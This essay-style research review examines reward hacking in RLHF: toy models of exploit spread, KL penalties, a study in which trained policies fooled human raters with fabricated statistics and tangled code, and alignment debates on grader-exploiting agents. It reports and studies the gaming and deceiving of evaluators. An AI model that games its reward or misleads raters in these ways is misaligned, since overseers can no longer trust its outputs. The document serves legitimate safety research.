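In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a 2-billion-parameter chat model trained for 600 steps with GRPO, using the 0-to-9 ratings it gave its own answers as rewards. Across 60 runs from the same starting model, with the same prompts in the same order, some ended in hyphenated word salad and others in readable self-praise, such as announcing "a full Band 10/10". The differences came from random sampling and from which of two questions asked for the rating. This is weak evidence about frozen reward models, because the grader changed along with the policy. The model also often gave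 itself a 9 before training, so the ratings may have done little to keep its text sensible.

### How long a rare exploit takes

If an exploit is rare but not absent, more training should eventually find it. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines this with a policy that chooses among a few actions, each with its own adjustable parameter. For action $i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and reward $r_i$, the average update to its parameter is proportional to

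$$\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. An action gains from being better than average and from being common. If two actions are equally good, the one that starts out more common pulls ahead.

Geodesic also considers an honest solution that earns an average reward of 0.8 and a hack that earns 1. If both start out equally likely, the policy learns the hack. If the hack starts out rare, the policy first learns the honest solution and looks well behaved, but it switches to the hack if training continues. With sampled updates, a few lucky draws can make the switch happen earlier, so runs from the same start can end differently.

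The update rule also implies how long the switch takes. With only these two actions, let $p$ be the probability of the hack and $g$ its lead in reward. Subtracting one update from the other gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p}=2g\,p\,(1-p)$$

While $p$ is small, $dp/dt\approx 2g\,p^2$, so the hack becomes common after a time of about

$$t\approx\frac{1}{2g\,p_0}$$

where $p_0$ is its starting probability. A hack that starts out 100 times rarer takes 100 times as long. For the repeated fragment in the illustration, $p_0$ is $e^{-700}$, or about $10^{-304}$, and no amount of training would be enough unless the policy got there in stages. Real language models share weights and can take such stages, which this model leaves out. Geodesic itself describes the models as aids to intuition, not proof that language models behave this way.

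Still, in some real runs the score changes little for a long time and then rises rapidly, as in TOMPA's attack on the Llama-based reward model and the training by Liu and colleagues. A short run can end before the rise begins.

Early stopping also limits how far policies move from their starting point in published work. A policy that always wrote the repeated fragment would be about 700 nats from its starting point. The garbled summaries of Stiennon and colleagues, among the most overtrained samples in print, came from a policy at about 250 nats. Researchers usually stop training well before a policy moves that far because quality has already fallen, so few runs test whether more training would turn readable exploits into gibberish.

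### Separating the three that remain

The effects of the starting point, the KL penalty and the length of training are hard to separate because all three depend on the base probability of the exploit. That probability determines how often the policy samples the exploit, how weak the penalty must be for the exploit to dominate, and how long the exploit takes to spread. TOMPA raised the base probability of gibberish, used no penalty, and trained for longer than many experiments do, so we can't tell from its success which of these mattered most.

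An experiment could distinguish between them by seeding an ordinary policy with the gibberish. The Llama version of TOMPA is convenient for this because its policy and reward model already share a vocabulary. Researchers would remove the mapping and train the policy in three ways.

The first run would start from the normal policy and train for perhaps 15,000 steps with no KL penalty. If the policy eventually began producing gibberish, short training would be a large part of why other policies haven't.

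The second would begin by fine-tuning the policy to write the kind of gibberish TOMPA found in about one response in 500, roughly the rate from which the planted backdoors spread. Its other responses would be fluent, so the gibberish would have to compete with good answers. If this run quickly turned to gibberish while the normal policy stayed readable for all 15,000 steps, the obstacle would be reaching the gibberish. A control run could plant equally strange text that scores low, to check that the reward and not the fine-tuning caused the change.

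The third would use the same planted policy and add a KL penalty, with raw scores so that $\beta$ means the same as in the formula. The result should depend on which policy the penalty measures distance from. Gibberish is only about 6 nats from the planted policy, so its 26-point lead should outweigh the penalty at any $\beta$ below about 4. It might be 700 nats from the original policy, in which case the penalty should outweigh the lead at any $\beta$ above 0.038. The policy would sample gibberish equally often at the start in both cases. If gibberish spread in one case and died out in the other at the same $\beta$, the difference would be due to the penalty alone.

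## Whether readable exploits are the milder kind

A policy that starts out fluent and trains briefly under a KL penalty will usually exploit its reward model in ordinary language. These readable exploits are milder than gibberish in that they are closer to good text, since a padded answer is still an answer. But harm also depends on whether anyone notices the exploit, and gibberish is very easy to notice. A developer who finds placeholder tokens in a few samples will discard the policy and lose a training run, but the same check can miss a confident wrong answer and let it reach users.

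### Wrong answers that people approve

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured whether ordinary RLHF makes a policy's mistakes harder for people to catch, using two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, the policy read a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers and argued for it. The correct answers came from people who had no time limit. In APPS, the policy wrote a program to solve a programming problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests. Problems had 34 tests on average.

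The researchers used PPO to train policies with 7 billion parameters. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of answers and arguments and the other on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' replies. They didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train a third, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. This rule imitates how raters checked programs in a pilot study, but it isn't a learned reward model, so the programming results are less direct evidence about reward models.

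Thirty-five native English speakers then judged the answers, taking up to three minutes on each. Ten computer science and engineering students judged the programs, taking up to ten minutes on each, and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
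|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. The last column covers only problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which problems the policy could solve don't affect it.

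On the questions, the raters' verdicts were at first only slightly more accurate than chance (50%), and they became less accurate after the policy was trained against the task-specific reward model. The raters didn't have time to read the passages properly (5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes), so they relied on the policy's argument. The result therefore applies to hurried raters, although Wen and colleagues point out that much of the feedback developers use comes from anonymous people who spend about a minute on it.

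The raters put at least as much effort into judging the trained policy's output. They used the full three minutes on both policies' answers, and they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the task and reward, made more errors on the trained policy's output, so a few gullible people don't explain the result.

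Both the starting and the trained policies made up evidence. The starting policy's inventions were sometimes irrelevant, and some of its arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained policy's arguments were consistent, and one persuaded a rater with fabricated statistics. The trained policy's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up reading them and relied on tests. One of these programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The starting policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

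As a check, the researchers also trained policies with actual correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and the remaining errors misled people far less often. So the policies could get better at the tasks, but the flawed rewards made them more convincing instead.

These exploits look mild by most of the tests used so far. They are readable, they work across prompts, and many readers would not call them bad. But they also transfer very well, fooling even people who had no part in the training. This makes them more harmful than padding, and much more harmful than a page of scrambled tokens that a reward model happens to score highly.

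A probe, a small network that reads a model's internal activations, did little better than chance at detecting flawed code written by the policy trained with RLHF. A similar probe had detected flawed code with 99.3% accuracy, where chance is 50%, in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. The detector that Beigi and colleagues built to recognize sycophancy and padding did much better than the first probe, but it read the reward model's activations, not the policy's.

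### Two sources of error

Wen and colleagues distinguish the reward used in training, the verdict of a human rater, and the real quality of the output. With all three on a common scale, the amount by which training overrates an output splits into two parts:

$$R_{\text{train}}-R^*=\big(R_{\text{train}}-R_{\text{human}}\big)+\big(R_{\text{human}}-R^*\big)$$

A reward can be wrong because the reward model fails to predict people's judgments or because people fail to recognize quality. TOMPA's gibberish exploits the first error, since no rater would prefer it to GPT-5's answers. A persuasive false argument exploits the second. Improving the reward model reduces only the first error, and a model that predicted raters perfectly would still reward every mistake they make.

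Much of the dispute over what today's exploits predict is about which of these errors will matter more. Zack M. Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* presents both sides through Simplicia, who is fairly optimistic about aligning AI with current methods, and Doomimir, who expects those methods to end in disaster. Simplicia cites an experiment on handwritten digits in which a network learned well from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label was slightly more common than the most common wrong one. She asks why biased human ratings shouldn't likewise cause only a small loss of performance.

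The dialogue ends before Doomimir answers fully, but the alignment researcher John Wentworth gave a full answer in the comments, partly in Doomimir's voice. He cited an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that raters' mistakes are systematic. Random errors in labels tend to cancel out, but a network that learns to predict people accurately also learns to predict their systematic mistakes, and a policy can then exploit those mistakes.

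The table above shows how Simplicia's condition can fail. Each answer has only two possible verdicts, so the correct one is more common whenever raters are wrong less than half the time. Raters were wrong about 42.9% of the starting policy's answers, but 58.5% after training against the task-specific reward model. With the general reward model, they were still wrong slightly less than half the time overall, but they approved 70.2% of the wrong answers they saw. The policy had moved toward outputs that raters judge unreliably, so the quality of the labels depended on the policy and got worse as it trained.

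This also limits how much fresh labels can help, since raters make mistakes that the gold model of Wolf and colleagues could not make. If the raters in these experiments had labeled another round of the trained policy's answers, they would often have marked its false arguments as good.

### Would scale and closeness to the starting model help?

Davis continued the argument in the comments, still writing as Simplicia. She weakly suspected that the garbled summaries reported by Stiennon and colleagues were artifacts of a small, 1.3-billion-parameter reward model. Larger reward models might not have such quirks, much as newer image generators lost the distortions of older ones.

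The evidence on this claim is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies were harder to overoptimize, but Adv-RM found severe errors in a reward model with 340 billion parameters. So scale seems to reduce the errors that ordinary training reaches, but it doesn't remove the rest. This evidence all concerns the first bracket, so we can infer little from it about whether scale helps with the raters' own mistakes.

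Wentworth had heard anecdotally from people who work with RLHF that larger policies exploit rater mistakes more. Simplicia answered that policy size made almost no difference in Gao and colleagues' experiments. But those experiments can't settle this, because they compared a proxy with a gold model and contained no human mistakes to exploit.

Simplicia's other reason for optimism is that a language model gets most of its abilities from predicting human text, and RLHF with a KL penalty keeps it near that starting point. She grants that some flattery is likely. A policy that threatened or bribed its raters would alarm her more, but she expects the KL penalty to discourage this because such behavior is far from what the starting policy does.

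Wentworth replied that policies don't threaten or bribe raters because doing so wouldn't work. He recalled a Boy Scout exercise in which each person had to get a partner to open a closed fist just by talking. Threats and empty promises failed. As he remembered it, only two people succeeded. One handed over a real dollar, and Wentworth tricked his partner into thinking the exercise was over. He expects policies to learn similar tricks, such as repeating a falsehood that raters believe or giving detailed citations that nobody has time to check.

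The condition derived earlier for the KL penalty supports him. An exploit can dominate if its lead in score exceeds $\beta$ times its surprisal under the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy already gives a persuasive false argument once in 100 responses, which is a surprisal of 4.6 nats. Even at $\beta=0.2$, the strength that stopped overoptimization in one of Coste and colleagues' experiments, a lead of about 0.92 points is enough. The repeated gibberish described earlier, at 700 nats, would need a lead of 140 points. The one-in-100 figure is an assumption, but the real figure may not be very low, since Wen and colleagues' starting policy already fabricated evidence. Keeping the policy close to human text protects against strange text, but less against misleading arguments, because human text contains plenty of them.

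Simplicia had cited the summarization experiments as a case where researchers noticed overoptimization and could study it. Wentworth's deeper objection was that those experiments used human ratings to measure quality, so they could not reveal where the ratings were wrong. To find such mistakes, researchers need a better standard than the training labels. The answers from readers without a time limit and the full sets of program tests are better standards, and researchers found the errors by using them. That supports Wentworth's claim that ordinary RLHF can produce errors raters miss. It also gives Simplicia some support, because researchers found the problem by experiment, in small models, before it had done much harm. It is unclear how they would find such errors in tasks where no better standard exists.

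### Can training remove the errors?

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, disagreed about this in a 2018 exchange that Davis quotes in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. Yudkowsky expected functions learned by gradient descent to contain "weird squiggles", inputs that look typical to the network but on which it departs from what people intended. He thought no realistic amount of computing power would remove all the squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find. Christiano's best guess was that classifying every slightly altered image correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most images correctly, but that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

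One group later trained a classifier only on adversarial images, using the labels the attack was designed to produce. The classifier still did well on ordinary images, so the alterations that cause the errors must contain patterns that really do help predict the label, even though people don't notice them. In the dialogue, Simplicia finds this hopeful, because a network that relies on the wrong useful patterns might learn to rely on others.

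A second experiment suggests that geometry is also a cause. Researchers trained a network to distinguish points on two spheres, one inside the other, in a high-dimensional space. After training on a million examples, the network made no errors on 10 million random points, yet its boundary between the spheres was wrong in most directions, so misclassified points had to exist. A reward model could likewise be right on every sampled response and still have errors that a search could find.

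Davis finds the experiments on adversarially trained networks most encouraging. An attack on one trained to read handwritten digits had to make changes that a person would recognize, such as erasing part of a 9 to turn it into a 4. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo trained photograph classifiers in a similar way and attacked them with larger alterations. These alterations also changed what people reported seeing when they viewed the images for up to 0.8 seconds, while random alterations of the same size had no effect on people. The changes were still fairly small, at a distance of 30 where two typical photographs are about 130 apart.

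Davis cautiously takes this as a clue that Christiano may be right. But the networks were robust only to some kinds of attack, and FAR.AI's speaker described progress on the general problem as very limited. Adv-RM stopped working against reward models after two rounds of retraining, but that was one attacker with one method. None of this directly tests Yudkowsky's claim, which is about what a far more powerful search could find.

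The results with photographs also suggest that readable exploits could be harmful. As image classifiers' judgments came closer to people's, the attacks that still worked on the classifiers began to work on people too. If reward models change in the same way, adversarial training will remove the gibberish first and leave the exploits that persuade raters. Adversarial training also depends on someone labeling the examples correctly, and raters would mislabel those exploits.

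### Policies that aim at the grade

Nothing described so far requires a policy to know that it has a grader. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, considers an agent that does know this and chooses among plans solely to get a high evaluation from its grader, which could be a person, a network or the agent's own model of a person. Such an agent has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader, because a high score serves its aim even if the grader gave it by mistake. Turner thinks no grader will be robust enough to withstand this, and that developers should therefore avoid building such agents.

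Part of the argument is statistical. The more options a grader rates, the more it tends to overrate the one it rates highest, an effect called the optimizer's curse. If all the plans are equally good and the grader's errors are normally distributed, the winner among 10 plans is overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, and the winner among a million by about 4.9. Turner has a worse problem in mind, which is that a large enough set of plans may include one that breaks the grader altogether.

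He contrasts two children. One cares about working hard at school, and the other cares about doing whatever their mother would evaluate as working hard. They behave alike at first, but as they get smarter, the second child has a reason to study the flaws in the mother's judgment and the first does not. Similarly, an agent that wants to make diamonds would avoid plans that merely trick it into believing it has made some, since those plans produce fewer diamonds.

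Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, agreed that the problem with graders is real but doubted that the alternative avoids it. Developers still have to instill the value, and they can make mistakes in doing so. A child, for example, might learn to value difficult work for its own sake, enroll in harder and harder courses, and get worse and worse grades. Similarly, an agent that seems to value diamonds might have learned to value clear, pretty rocks and go on to make quartz. Shah also argued that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, only robust enough that the agent can't exploit the grader's errors.

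Turner replied that an agent with slightly wrong values may make errors by accident but doesn't search for them, and that values can be imperfect without leading to disaster. Shah answered that a wrong value also directs a powerful search toward the wrong outcome. They disagree mostly about which mistake is easier to avoid, and experiments with frozen reward models don't test that.

Those experiments also don't show that overtrained policies are the kind of agent Turner describes. He says his argument is about how a trained agent makes decisions, not about the use of a grader in training. A policy can learn to pad its answers, or to write TOMPA's gibberish, without any representation of a reward model. The strangeness of an exploit is therefore poor evidence of whether the policy was trying to fool anyone.

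Testing whether a policy acts on beliefs about its grader requires an experiment in which the grader's preferences differ from everyone else's. If a policy did act on such beliefs, one reason to expect exploits to stay limited would be weaker, because the policy could work out an exploit it had never tried instead of having to sample one by chance. It would probably find readable exploits more easily than unreadable ones, because human writing contains a lot of information about what persuades people and almost none about which strings of reserved tokens a particular reward model overrates.
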